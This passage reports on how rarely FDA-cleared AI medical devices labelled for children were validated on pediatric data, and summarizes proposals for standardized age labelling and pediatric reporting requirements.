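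A device's label may mention children even if no one tested the device on them. Laborie and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 149 AI devices labelled for use in children, a broader group than the 42 above. The validation data included children for 28 of these devices and only adults for 22. There was no information for the other 99.

Tests for differences between age groups are just as rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 60 of the 691 devices cleared by 2023 reported any assessment of bias, and 37 of those 60 reported one that covered age. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* later counted 1,059 cleared devices in radiology alone, and notes that the most common route to clearance requires only that a product be substantially equivalent to an existing one.

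Zapotoczny and colleagues propose that the FDA record the intended ages of every device in a standard form. For devices marketed for all ages, they want it to require, or at least strongly encourage, developers to report results for children or justify leaving them out. They also suggest wider use of FDA-preapproved plans that let developers update devices already on the market. For a chest X-ray classifier, such a plan could specify how many diagnosed children of each age the developer must collect data from before changing an operating point or recalibrating the scores.
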